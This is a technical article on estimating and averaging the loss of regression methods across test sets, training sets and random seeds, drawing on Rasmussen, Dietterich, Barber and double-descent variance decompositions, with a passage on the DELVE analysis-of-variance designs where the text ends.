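# Sources of variance in evaluating a learned regression method, and how to average loss over them

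## What is being estimated when a regression method is tested

Regression means predicting a number from other measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location. A regression method learns the relationship between them from training cases, which include both the measurements (the inputs) and the number to predict (the target). To find out how well the method has learned, a researcher holds back other cases, the test set, has the method predict their targets from the inputs alone, and averages the errors.

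That average depends partly on chance, because a different test set or training set would have given a somewhat different figure. Neural networks and many other current methods also use random numbers during training, so two runs on identical data can produce different predictions. To draw a general conclusion about the method, a researcher has to decide which of these sources of variation to average over, then estimate how far the measured loss may be from that average.

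### Loss, method and predictor

A loss function assigns a number to a single error. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and target, and absolute loss is the size of the difference, so a prediction of 7 for a true value of 10 has a squared loss of 9 and an absolute loss of 3. Rasmussen, Neal and colleagues (1996) point out in *The DELVE Manual*, the guide to a University of Toronto software environment for comparing learning methods, that the best guess under squared loss is the mean of the values the target might take, while the best guess under absolute loss is their median. The mean and median can differ greatly for a skewed target such as income. Squaring also gives a few large errors a great deal of weight, which tends to make the average squared loss vary more from one test set to the next.

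A method is the procedure that turns a training set, plus any random numbers it uses, into a predictor, which is the fitted function from a single training run. For example, least squares is a method, and the line it fits to a particular set of 50 points is a predictor. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the method as a function of two arguments, a dataset and a seed between 0 and 1 that determines the method's random choices. The same dataset and seed always give the same predictor, and changing either usually gives a different one.

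Tuning is also part of the method being tested. Many methods have settings that the user picks by trying several values on a validation set, a portion of the data set aside for this. Rasmussen (1996), in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Gaussian Processes and other Methods for Non-Linear Regression*, counts the validation cases as part of the training set, since they help to fit the predictor. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, treat early stopping and choosing among saved versions of a network the same way, provided that all the data used for selection come from the training data. If a method is hard to tune, its measured loss will then include the extra loss from imperfect tuning, as it would in real use.

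### Five sources of variation

Rasmussen starts from the smallest possible experiment, in which a researcher trains a method on one training set and measures its loss on one test case. Five things can differ when the researcher repeats it.

1. The test case. Some cases are harder to predict than others.
2. The training set. A different sample of cases yields a different predictor.
3. The initialisation of the method, such as the random weights from which a neural network starts.
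4. Random steps during training, such as the order in which a network receives its training cases.
5. Random steps during prediction, after training has finished.

Randomness in prediction is probably the least familiar of these. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that have it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the trained network 50 times on each input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and combines the 50 outputs. Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution over the network's weights and draws 50 sets of weights from it at test time. With either method, the same trained network can give slightly different predictions for the same input on two occasions. Least squares has none of the last three sources on the list, because the same data always produce the same line, and that line always gives the same prediction for the same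 input.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) divides the sources of variance differently, into four: the test data, the training data, the algorithm's internal randomness, and random mislabelling of the test cases. The paper is mainly about classification (predicting a category instead of a number). The regression counterpart of mislabelling is noise in the target, as when two houses with identical inputs sell at different prices. Rasmussen's list needs no separate entry for this noise, because drawing a test case means drawing an input together with its noisy target. Under squared loss, though, no predictor can have an average loss below the variance of the noise.

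### The expected loss

Rasmussen defines the quantity he wants to estimate, which he calls generalisation error, as the average loss over all five sources at once:

$$G(n)=\int L\big[F_{r_i,r_t,r_p}(D_n,x),\,t\big]\;p(x,t)\,p(D_n)\,p(r_i)\,p(r_t)\,p(r_p)\;dx\,dt\,dD_n\,dr_i\,dr_t\,dr_p$$

Here $D_n$ is a training set of n cases, x is the input of a test case and t is its true target. F is the method, which uses $D_n$ and x to produce a prediction. Its subscripts are the random numbers it uses in initialisation ($r_i$), training ($r_t$) and prediction ($r_p$). L is the loss of the prediction when the true target is t. Each p is a probability distribution, with p(x, t) covering test cases, $p(D_n)$ covering training sets and the other three covering the random numbers. Multiplying the loss by these probabilities and integrating gives G(n), the expected loss at training-set size n. This is the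 long-run average loss from repeatedly drawing a training set and random numbers, training the method, and recording its loss on one newly drawn test case.

The averaging can proceed in stages, and one of the stages has a use of its own. Hold the training set and the training randomness fixed, which means holding one predictor fixed, and average only over test cases and any random numbers used in prediction. The result is the predictor loss R. Averaging R over training sets and over the randomness of training then gives back the full quantity:

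$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on a new case}\mid\text{this predictor}\big],\qquad G(n)=\mathbb{E}[R]$$

R is a property of one predictor and changes whenever someone retrains on new data or with a new seed. G(n) is a fixed number that depends on the method, the training-set size and the source of the cases. Luo and Barber call R model risk and G(n) algorithm risk. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call them risk and expected risk in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They put "the" in quotation marks because authors who propose confidence intervals for the generalisation error quite often don't specify which of the two they mean.

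G(n) also changes with n, sometimes steeply, and a plot of G(n) against n is the method's learning curve. In Rasmussen's view, the researcher's interests determine n. An experimenter who wants to know how a method performs when trained on 1,000 cases can't train it on 200 instead just to save computation.

Many papers prefer to report root-mean-square error because it has the same units as the target. G(n) is an average of losses on individual cases, so under squared loss it is estimated by averaging the squared losses. The square root is taken only after all the averaging is done. For example, if two training runs have mean squared losses of 1 and 9, the average is 5, and its root is about 2.24. Averaging the separate roots, 1 and 3, gives 2 instead.

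### Who needs R and who needs G(n)

Dietterich illustrates the two questions with two products. A medical instrument company wants to sell a device that classifies blood cells. It collects cells, has an expert label them, trains a classifier and builds that classifier into every device. Its customers will only ever use this one predictor, so the company cares about R. A software company wants to sell an e-mail program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. It has to choose a learning method that will later train on thousands of training sets the company has never seen, so it cares about G(n). Dietterich notes that the same distinction applies to regression, with expected squared error in place of accuracy.

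Researchers are mostly in the software company's position. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, say that R matters to a practitioner who deploys a specific model, while the average over training sets matters to a researcher who compares fitting algorithms. Luo and Barber add that a researcher who demonstrates a new method on one dataset implicitly claims that it will also do well on others. They think people routinely confuse claims about a method with claims about a fitted model. For example, someone writes that logistic regression performs well on a problem, which is a claim about a method, but supports it with the test loss of one fitted model.

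Rasmussen raises a fair objection to averaging over training sets: in an application, the user has one particular training set, so the others seem irrelevant. He answers that people run empirical evaluations to learn how methods will perform on other datasets with similar characteristics, and those datasets won't share the peculiarities of the training set used in the study. He argues that the averaging is especially necessary for the confidence interval around the estimate. This seems right for benchmarks, but a user who will train only once wants R, and can estimate it from a single training run given enough spare test cases.

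Researchers often have no spare test cases, which makes R the harder of the two quantities to estimate. They usually fall back on cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. For ordinary least squares, Bates and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is closer on average to the expected loss over training sets than to R, the loss of the predictor the user holds.

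According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the distinction between R and G(n) is negligible for confidence intervals when the method's risk converges faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the training set grows, as it does for sufficiently simple learners under squared loss. Flexible methods such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) usually don't converge this fast when there are many inputs, and then R and G(n) can differ substantially.

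### The two parts of a test loss's variance

A real experiment has a finite number J of test cases, and the average loss of one predictor over them, the test loss, is only an estimate of R. If a researcher repeats the whole experiment with a fresh training set, fresh seed and fresh test set, the variance of the test loss obeys the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test loss})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test loss}\mid\text{predictor})\big]}_{\text{noise from finite test data}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R)}_{\text{variation between training runs}}$$

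Test-data noise is the variance that remains when the predictor is fixed and only the test cases change. With J independent cases, it equals the variance of a single case's loss, averaged over predictors, divided by J. The other part, the variance of R itself, does not depend on J. Suppose the single-case variance averages 4 and the variance of R is 0.04. With 100 test cases, each part contributes 0.04. With 10,000, the test-data noise falls to 0.0004 but the variance between training runs is still 0.04, so adding more test cases would barely reduce the total variance. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues say that test-data noise usually dominates for stable methods such as linear regression, and that the balance often depends on the method.

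The same law splits Var(R) again, into a training-set component and a seed component:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance across training sets of the loss averaged over all seeds, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the loss across seeds on the same training set, averaged over training sets.

Whether a measured variance contains all these parts depends on what the experimenter redraws. Zhan and colleagues state the same law for a score for whole predictive distributions, then run 50 repetitions with new training sets but a single held-out test set per dataset. The spread among the 50 scores reflects variation from training, but not from which cases are in the test set, because all 50 use the same test set. Eve and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the common practice of retraining a network several times on one fixed division of the data.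 Part of the gap between a predictor's test loss and its R comes from which cases are in the test set, and every run on that division shares that part. Averaging over seeds shrinks only the part that differs from run to run, which is zero for a deterministic method.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Papers often report a number after a ± sign without defining it. According to *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025), medical journals use the standard deviation to reflect the spread of the data and the standard error to indicate the precision of the mean. For a regression method, the standard deviation of R over training runs describes how much R may differ from one run to the next, and the standard error describes how far the average of the runs may lie from G(n). More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but don't make it smaller.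 They do reduce the standard error, which for k independent results is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{k}$.

People misjudge independence, as an invented example shows. A researcher trains a method with two seeds on each of three separate training sets of the same size. The test set is so large that each test loss practically equals R.

| Training set | First seed | Second seed | Average |
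|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The mean of the six losses, 1.2, estimates G(n). Their variance, dividing by six, is 0.067. Of this, 0.047 is between the three training-set averages and 0.020 is between seeds within a training set, so about 70% of the variance comes from the training sets.

The two seeds run on each training set share whatever is peculiar about that set, so the six losses give only three independent results, the averages 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0. Their standard deviation is 0.26 and the standard error is $0.26/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.15. This is a rough figure, since three results are very few from which to estimate a spread. Treating all six losses as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.28 and understate the standard error as $0.28/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.12.

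Now consider someone who holds only training set B. Two seeds give an average of 1.5. Suppose that 1.5 is also B's average over all possible seeds, and that the spread between seeds stays as it is in the table. After 100 seeds the standard error, computed from the seeds alone, is about 0.014, and the report reads 1.50 ± 0.01. As a statement about training set B this is correct. As an estimate of G(n) it is 0.3 away from the three-set mean, some twenty of its own standard errors. The variance of an average over M seeds on one training set, measured around G(n), is

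$$\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{M}$$

and no number of seeds touches $\sigma_T^2$. Nor can the person holding B find out how large $\sigma_T^2$ is, since that takes at least two training sets. Rasmussen wrote in 1996 that the usual single-training-set experiment leaves this uncertainty impossible to estimate, and that researchers "silently ignored" the fact. The standard way to estimate the components from a table like the one above is analysis of variance.

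### Independent cases from one distribution

The definitions of R and G(n) above assume that all training and test cases are drawn independently from one distribution. Rasmussen calls this a simplification that holds well for many prediction tasks and names time series as the important exception, because consecutive observations depend on one another. His framework also leaves out settings where the distribution drifts or the learner chooses its own training cases, and methods that use several test inputs together to make predictions.

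Dependence between cases is most harmful when it links a training case to a test case. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of photographs of cars, several of each car from different angles, where the task is to name the make. If some pictures of one car are in the training set and others are in the test set, a method can get a test picture right by recognising a scratch on the bumper. The measured loss is then lower than it would be on new cars. They recommend putting all pictures of one car in the same set and, for data with a meaningful order, leaving a gap of unused cases between the training and test sets.

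They had hoped to collect only datasets whose cases were independent, but gave up because so many otherwise interesting datasets might have dependencies between cases. For some of these, they suggest selecting cases at random, which makes the task consistent with the independence assumption but may turn it into one that nobody faces in practice. For example, a loss measured on shuffled monthly records estimates G(n) for filling in a missing month from the months around it. Forecasting from past months alone is a different task, and probably a harder one.

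## Cases where the expected loss can be calculated exactly

For a few simple methods, we can derive a formula for G(n) instead of running an experiment, by assuming a distribution for the inputs and the noise and averaging over every possible training set. Least squares with Gaussian inputs is the most useful case, because the algebra gives the whole distribution of R across training sets as well as its mean.

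### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

Suppose each case has d inputs, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Least squares without a constant term estimates the d weights by minimising the sum of squared errors on n training cases.

Write $\beta$ for the true weights and $\hat\beta$ for the estimated ones. On a new case the prediction misses because of the noise in that case's target and because the weights are wrong. The inputs are independent and have variance 1, so averaging the squared miss over all new cases gives

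$$R=s^2+\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\beta_i-\beta_i)^2$$

Now let X be the table of training inputs, with n rows and d columns. If X stays fixed and only the noise in the training targets varies, the weight errors are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $s^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, start from this fact to prove a classical result. Over all Gaussian training sets, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1. Each of the d weights therefore adds $s^2/(n-d-1)$ to the expected loss:

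$$G(n)=s^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right),\qquad n>d+1$$

Correlated Gaussian inputs give the same formula, because least squares makes the same predictions after any reversible linear mixing of its inputs.

To get the distribution of R, write the vector of weight errors as $s(X^\top X)^{-1/2}z$, where z holds d independent standard Gaussian numbers that do not depend on X. Then $R-s^2=s^2\,z^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}z$. By a standard property of Gaussian data tables, this equals $s^2$ times a ratio. The numerator is a sum of d squared standard Gaussian numbers, and the denominator is an independent sum of n − d + 1 of them. An F variable is the same kind of ratio with averages in place of sums, so

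$$R-s^2=s^2\,\frac{d}{n-d+1}\,F_{d,\,n-d+1}$$

The mean of this F variable is (n − d + 1)/(n − d − 1), which gives back the formula for G(n). Its variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{2d(n-1)\,s^4}{(n-d-1)^2(n-d-3)},\qquad n>d+3$$

With 10 inputs, 31 training cases and noise variance 1, the excess over the noise is 10/20, so the mean of R is 1.5. The variance of R is 600/7,200, or 0.083, and its standard deviation across training sets is 0.29. *Finite Size Effects in Neural Network Algorithms*, Barber's doctoral thesis (1996), derives exact moments for this model that lead to the same figure. The distribution is skewed, and about nine training sets in ten give an R between 1.17 and 2.05.

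A finite test set also adds noise. For a fixed predictor, the error on a new case is Gaussian with variance R, so the squared error has variance $2R^2$. Over training sets, R has mean 1.5 and variance 0.083, so the average of $2R^2$ is 2 × (1.5² + 0.083) = 4.67. With 200 test cases, the variance from testing is 4.67/200, which is a standard deviation of 0.15. Combined with the variance from the training set, the total standard deviation is 0.33. The two sources contribute equally when there are 4.67/0.083 = 56 test cases.

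Barber finds that in large linear models, with or without a penalty on the weights, the variance of a single case's loss is close to twice the square of the mean loss. The noise from a test set of $J$ cases is therefore about $\sqrt{2/J}$ of the mean loss, or 10% for 200 cases. This rule assumes Gaussian errors, and test losses will be noisier for a method that occasionally makes huge errors.

### The peak in loss near n = d

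G(n) grows without limit as n falls towards d + 1. The following values are for the same 10 inputs and noise variance 1.

| Training cases n | G(n) | Standard deviation of R across training sets | Test cases at which the two sources are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.33 | 5.37 | 3 |
| 21 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 18 |
| 31 | 1.50 | 0.29 | 56 |
| 51 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 192 |
| 111 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1,080 |

The blow-up comes from the denominator of the F ratio, which is a sum of n − d + 1 squared numbers. That is 22 numbers when n is 31 but only three when n is 12. A sum of three squares is quite often close to zero, and dividing by it then gives a very large loss. This corresponds to a training set in which some combination of inputs barely varies from case to case, as often happens when the set is small. Least squares still has to estimate a slope along that combination, and a little noise in the targets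 causes a large error in the slope. With one input and one training case, the slope is y/x, which is very unreliable when x is near zero.

With 12 cases, G(n) is 11, but half of all training sets give an R below about 5. Because the variance of R is infinite, the average over a modest number of runs will usually be well below G(n). With 11 cases, every training set gives a finite R, but the mean over training sets is infinite.

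At the other end of the table, the variance of R shrinks roughly as $2d s^4/n^2$. The number of test cases needed to make the two sources of variance equal grows as $n^2/d$, so test-data noise becomes the main source.

Below d training cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Barber analyses the pseudo-inverse rule, which picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the noise-free part of the target has variance 1 and its weights point in a random direction, the expected loss for n < d − 1 is

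$$G(n)=1-\frac{n}{d}+s^2\,\frac{d-1}{d-n-1}$$

With 20 inputs and noise variance 0.2, the expected loss is 1.2 with no training data, when the method always predicts zero. It is 0.92 with 10 training cases, 3.9 with 18, and 0.41 with 40, which is past the peak. Training on 18 cases gives more than three times the loss of always predicting zero.

The peak appears when the model is fitted without a penalty. Barber shows that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, reduces both the expected loss and the variance of the test loss. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove for a related family of models that more training data never raises the expected loss if the penalty is set to its best value for each training set size.

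Barber also used his variances to choose how many cases to hold back for testing from a dataset of fixed size, by minimising the sum of the expected loss and one standard deviation of test-data noise. For 200 cases, 100 inputs, noise variance 0.2 and a little weight decay, the best test set had about 24 cases. When the model and the dataset grow together, the best test set size usually grows as $d^{2/3}$, so its share of the data falls. It grows in proportion to d instead when the noise is strong and the dataset is not much larger than d, because training on nearly all the cases would then put the method at the peak in expected loss, and it does better with fewer training cases.

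### Inputs that are not Gaussian, and inputs left out

The formulas assume Gaussian inputs, but real inputs often have more extreme values. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated heavy-tailed inputs and found that the formulas understate the loss when the training set is small. The formulas can hardly overstate it. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) proves a lower bound on the excess loss that holds for any input distribution, provided that the target is linear in the inputs. When n is well above d, the Gaussian value is only slightly above this bound, so no other input distribution can give a much lower loss. The least-squares formula is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate.

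The formulas also assume that the method uses every input that matters. Sudjianto and Burakov work out what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the method sees only r of the d independent inputs, and the missing ones contribute variance B to the target. They then act as extra noise:

$$G(n)=s^2+B+\frac{r\,(s^2+B)}{n-r-1}$$

Dropping inputs can lower the expected loss. With 10 inputs, 31 training cases and noise variance 1, dropping five inputs that together contribute only 0.1 to the target's variance lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.32. The two regressions tie at 61 cases, and beyond that the full regression has the lower loss, so a comparison at 31 cases would give the wrong answer for someone who plans to train on 100. The result is exact only because uncorrelated Gaussian inputs are also independent. The inputs must also be chosen before seeing the data, so the calculation doesn't cover methods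 that select inputs using the training targets or tune themselves on a validation set.

### Averaging losses and averaging predictions

For methods that use random numbers, two different quantities go by the name of variance, and people often confuse them.

The variance of predictions describes how much the prediction for one fixed input changes from run to run. Under squared loss it is part of the expected loss. Let $f_m(x)$ be the prediction from seed m, $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over seeds and t the target. Then

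$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[(f_m(x)-t)^2\big]}_{\text{average loss}}=\underbrace{(\bar f(x)-t)^2}_{\text{loss of the averaged prediction}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[(f_m(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance of predictions}}$$

This follows from writing $f_m-t$ as $(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-t)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from $\bar f$ average to zero. For example, if two seeds predict 8 and 14 for a target of 10, their losses are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The averaged prediction is 11, which has a loss of 1, and the variance of the predictions is 9, so the two add up to the mean loss.

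The variance of the measured loss, by contrast, adds nothing to G(n) and only widens the error bar around an estimate of it.

Barber's thesis has a model in which both are exact. In what he calls Gibbs learning, the method does not stop at the least-squares weights but draws weights at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on them. A parameter T, the temperature, sets the spread of the draws, and the expected loss is

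$$G(n)=s^2+\Big(s^2+\frac{T}{2}\Big)\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

With 10 inputs, 31 cases and noise variance 1 again, and T set to 2, the expected loss is 2.0. Averaging the predictions from many seeds trained on the same data cancels the random draws and gives the ordinary least squares predictions, which have an expected loss of 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is the variance of predictions across seeds.

From Barber's moments, the variance of R is 0.333, of which the training-set component $\sigma_T^2$ is 0.095 and the seed component $\sigma_S^2$ is 0.238. If a researcher trains 10 seeds on one training set, averaging the 10 losses gives an estimate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Averaging the 10 predictions before measuring the loss gives an estimate of 1.55, which is the expected loss of a different method that takes 10 times as much computation to train. A paper that reports this as the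 original method's loss makes the method look better than it is for anyone who trains it once.

Under absolute loss, averaging predictions still can't do worse than the average of the separate losses, but the gap no longer equals the variance.

Large variance in predictions does not imply large variance in loss. Ordinary least squares has the same expected loss (1.5) and variance of predictions (0.5) with 1,000 inputs and 3,001 training cases as with 10 inputs and 31 cases, but the standard deviation of R is 0.027 instead of 0.29. Each weight's contribution to the loss varies as much relative to its mean in both cases, but these variations average out more over 1,000 weights than over 10, which physicists call self-averaging.

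### Splitting the variance of predictions

Since 2020, theorists have calculated the variance of predictions for the random-feature model, a method closer to a neural network. It is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so only the second layer learns, by ridge regression (least squares plus weight decay). The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and training cases go to infinity in fixed proportion.

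Three things make the predictions of this model vary: the training inputs, the noise in the training targets (label noise) and the initial weights. Dividing the variance among them is harder than it looks, because they interact. Suppose two seeds and two training sets give these predictions for the same test input:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | −1 |
| Seed B | −1 | 1 |

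All of the variance comes from the interaction between the training set and the seed. The average prediction over seeds is zero for both training sets, and the average over training sets is zero for both seeds. Changing only the seed or only the training set still changes the prediction, so varying just one of them can make it look like the source of the variance.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the combinations terms of their own. With P for the initial weights, X for the training inputs and ε for the label noise, the variance is a sum of seven parts:

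$$V=V_P+V_X+V_\varepsilon+V_{PX}+V_{P\varepsilon}+V_{X\varepsilon}+V_{PX\varepsilon}$$

Here $V_P$ is the variance across initial weights of the prediction averaged over everything else. $V_{PX}$ is the variance that P and X explain together, less $V_P$ and $V_X$, and the other terms follow the same pattern. For ordinary least squares, only $V_{X\varepsilon}$ is non-zero, because averaging the fitted weights over the noise gives the true weights for any inputs, and averaging them over the inputs gives the true weights for any noise. The second average works because an error in one target pushes a weight up or down depending on the sign of the corresponding input, so these effects cancel on average.

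In the random-feature model, $V_\varepsilon$ and $V_{P\varepsilon}$ are zero too. The loss has a peak where the number of features equals the number of training cases, which corresponds to n = d in least squares. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, $V_{PX}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ become infinite at the peak and every other part stays finite. The peak therefore appears even without label noise, though noise makes it higher.

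Earlier work had divided the same variance in stages, and the answers depended on the order of the stages. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) removed the effect of label noise first, then initialisation, then the sampling of inputs, and concluded that noise and initialisation cause the peak. *What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) shows that, in a similar linear network, whichever of initialisation and sampling is taken first is the dominant source over a wide range of training-set sizes, because its share includes the large interaction between the two. Lin and Dobriban advise anyone who discusses the effect of initialisation to say which interactions it includes.

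The same advice applies to the variance of R. The seed component $\sigma_S^2$ includes the interaction between seeds and training sets, while $\sigma_T^2$ doesn't. A large $\sigma_S^2$ may mean that some seeds are bad on every training set, or that different seeds are bad on different training sets. An experimenter who uses fresh seeds for every training set can't tell which is true.

The split also determines how averaging predictions affects the loss. Adlam and Pennington consider $k_P$ initialisations trained on each of $k_D$ training sets. Averaging all the predictions divides $V_P$ by $k_P$, divides $V_X$ and $V_{X\varepsilon}$ by $k_D$, and divides $V_{PX}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ by $k_P k_D$. The bias, which is the squared error of the fully averaged prediction, doesn't change. Averaging over either initialisations or training sets is therefore enough to flatten the peak.

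With a single training set, more seeds reduce only the parts of the variance that involve P. d'Ascoli and colleagues find that averaging over infinitely many seeds beats a single model of the same size as each averaged one, even if the single model has the best penalty. Ruben and colleagues instead fix the total number of features, and prove that one large model with a tuned penalty beats any number of smaller ones. Because the result depends on the size of the single model, a benchmark should list an averaged predictor as a separate method, next to single models that use similar compute.

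Several papers have since extended the formulas. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, cover a much wider class of random-feature models and find a regime in which variance due to the features limits performance, even though the model has more features than training cases. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) adds altered copies of the training cases. In filling in missing parts of handwritten digits, its formulas stay close to the measured loss, bias and variance, and the copies help mainly by reducing variance. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives limiting formulas for the variance of predictions when a linear network learns features in a single step.

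These calculations can't supply an error bar, because in the infinite limit every predictor's loss equals G(n). The variance of R is therefore zero, although the variance of predictions is not. The calculations also leave out much of how people train networks. For example, d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that ridge regression has no random order of training cases, so the formulas don't include that source of variance.

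Fixed first-layer weights are a bigger restriction. The same paper tested its effect using five-layer networks on a two-class image task, with a scaling factor that controlled how far the weights moved from their starting values. When the weights barely moved, the error of 20 averaged networks levelled off beyond the peak, as the theory predicts. When the weights moved more, the error dipped near the peak and then rose as the networks grew. For a network that learns its own features, the formulas are probably a fair guide to which sources interact, but a poor guide to the size of each part.

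### Averages for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses the noise variance and a covariance function, which gives how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. The regression method combines these with the training cases to give a mean prediction and a variance at every input. If the true function comes from the chosen distribution, the variance at an input equals the expected squared error there, excluding the noise in the test target. This variance depends on the training inputs but not on the training targets, so two of the averages in G(n), over the noise and over the true function, can be calculated without any targets.

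The loss must still be averaged over training inputs. Williams and Vivarelli (1998), in *Upper and lower bounds on the learning curve for Gaussian processes*, derive bounds on this average because it is very hard to calculate exactly, since the inputs enter through the inverse of a matrix with one row per training case. When the covariance function is right, adding a training case can never raise the expected loss, which rules out a peak like the one in least squares. It also means that the loss after n cases is no greater than the smallest loss that any one of them would give alone. Williams and Vivarelli average this smallest loss over training sets for one-dimensional inputs. With the wrong covariance function, the expected loss is higher.

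Sollich, in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes*, breaks the covariance function into independent components, where component i has prior variance $\lambda_i$. This gives an exact expression for the loss on a given set of training inputs, and he then approximates the average over such sets. Write e(n) for G(n) − s². The simplest approximation ignores the differences between training sets:

$$e(n)\approx\sum_i\frac{1}{1/\lambda_i+n/s^2}$$

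His best approximation puts e(n) on both sides:

$$e(n)\approx\sum_i\frac{1}{1/\lambda_i+n/(s^2+e(n))}$$

The part of the function that the method has not yet learned now behaves like additional noise, so each training case provides less information while the loss is still high. Least squares provides a check, since it corresponds to $d$ components with very large prior variance. The simple formula then gives $s^2d/n$ and the better one gives $s^2d/(n-d)$. With 10 inputs, 31 cases and $s^2 = 1$, the simple formula gives 0.32 and the better one 0.48, while the exact value is 0.50.

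Sollich compared his approximations with simulations for smooth and rough functions of one or two inputs. With noise variance 0.1 and one input, the better formula was indistinguishable from the simulated learning curve. With noise variance 0.001, it had the right shape but was least accurate in the middle of the curve. Earlier upper and lower bounds by Manfred Opper were often 10 to 100 times apart. Williams and Vivarelli's bound worked well for rough functions and small n, but it never falls below the noise variance, so it is not useful later in the curve.

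These calculations average over true functions as well as training sets, whereas a real regression problem has one true function. They therefore give the expected loss over a family of problems, which applies to a particular problem only as far as the covariance function describes that problem. Sollich left how much the loss varies across training sets to future work.

### Analytic bootstrap averages

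Malzahn and Opper, in *A Statistical Mechanics Approach to Approximate Analytical Bootstrap Averages*, start from a real dataset of N cases instead of assuming a distribution for the data. Their training sets are bootstrap samples, each made of m cases drawn from the dataset at random with replacement. They calculate the average loss on each case over all the samples that don't contain it, without the usual procedure of drawing many samples and retraining the method on each.

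The experimenter chooses how to draw a bootstrap sample, so the distribution of the number of times each case appears is known exactly. For a sample of m cases drawn from N, Malzahn and Opper approximate these counts as independent Poisson variables with mean m/N. They average over the counts with the replica method, which d'Ascoli and colleagues also use. This technique from statistical physics lacks a full mathematical justification. Malzahn and Opper use a Gaussian approximation to make the remaining integrals tractable.

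A test using Gaussian-process regression on 1,000 cases from Abalone, a standard dataset about shellfish, compared the calculated losses with those from actual retraining. They matched well for samples smaller than the dataset, under both squared loss and a loss that ignores small errors, but less well for samples larger than the dataset. The calculation was much faster than retraining.

The result is an average over resamples of one dataset, which is not quite G(n). A bootstrap sample of 1,000 draws from 1,000 cases contains about 632 different cases, so the loss after training on it is closer to the loss after training on 632 cases. If the original 1,000 cases are an unusual sample of the population, that affects every resample.

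## Experiments with separate training sets and analysis of variance

A researcher with enough data can train the method on several training sets with no cases in common, instead of resampling one dataset. This gives independent predictors, and the spread of their losses is direct evidence of how much the training set matters. In 1996 the DELVE project in Toronto built its software, datasets and archive of results around experiments of this kind. According to its University of Toronto home page, *Data for Evaluating Learning in Valid Experiments*, the project is now "in abeyance" and nobody actively maintains the software. The designs can still be used without the software because they need only a table of losses.

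The easiest experiment to analyse would use a new training set for each test case, which makes all the losses independent. Rasmussen rejects it because it wastes data and needs far too many training runs. Testing each predictor on many cases takes little extra work, but losses from the same predictor are not independent. Analysis of variance accounts for this by dividing the variation in a table of losses among its sources.

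DELVE first reserves cases for testing, then divides the rest into disjoint training sets. Rasmussen and colleagues give an example with 500 cases, 340 of them reserved for testing. The remaining 160 can form two training sets of 80, four of 40 or eight of 20. They could also form a single set of 160, but the standard scheme uses at least two sets. Overlapping training sets, as in cross-validation, could be larger, but the losses would depend on one another in ways that Rasmussen found hard to model.

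### A separate test set for each training set

With simulated data, test cases are nearly free, so each of the I training sets can have its own J test cases. DELVE's name for this is the hierarchical design. The model for the losses is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the loss on test case j of the predictor from training set i. Here μ is the expected loss G(n), and $a_i$ is how far the predictor's R lies above or below it. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, covers the difficulty of the test case, its interaction with the training set and any randomness in prediction. Each training run has its own seed, so the variance of $a_i$, written $\sigma_a^2$, is the whole of Var(R), or $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2$.

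The average of all IJ losses, $\bar y$, estimates G(n), with standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{IJ}}$$
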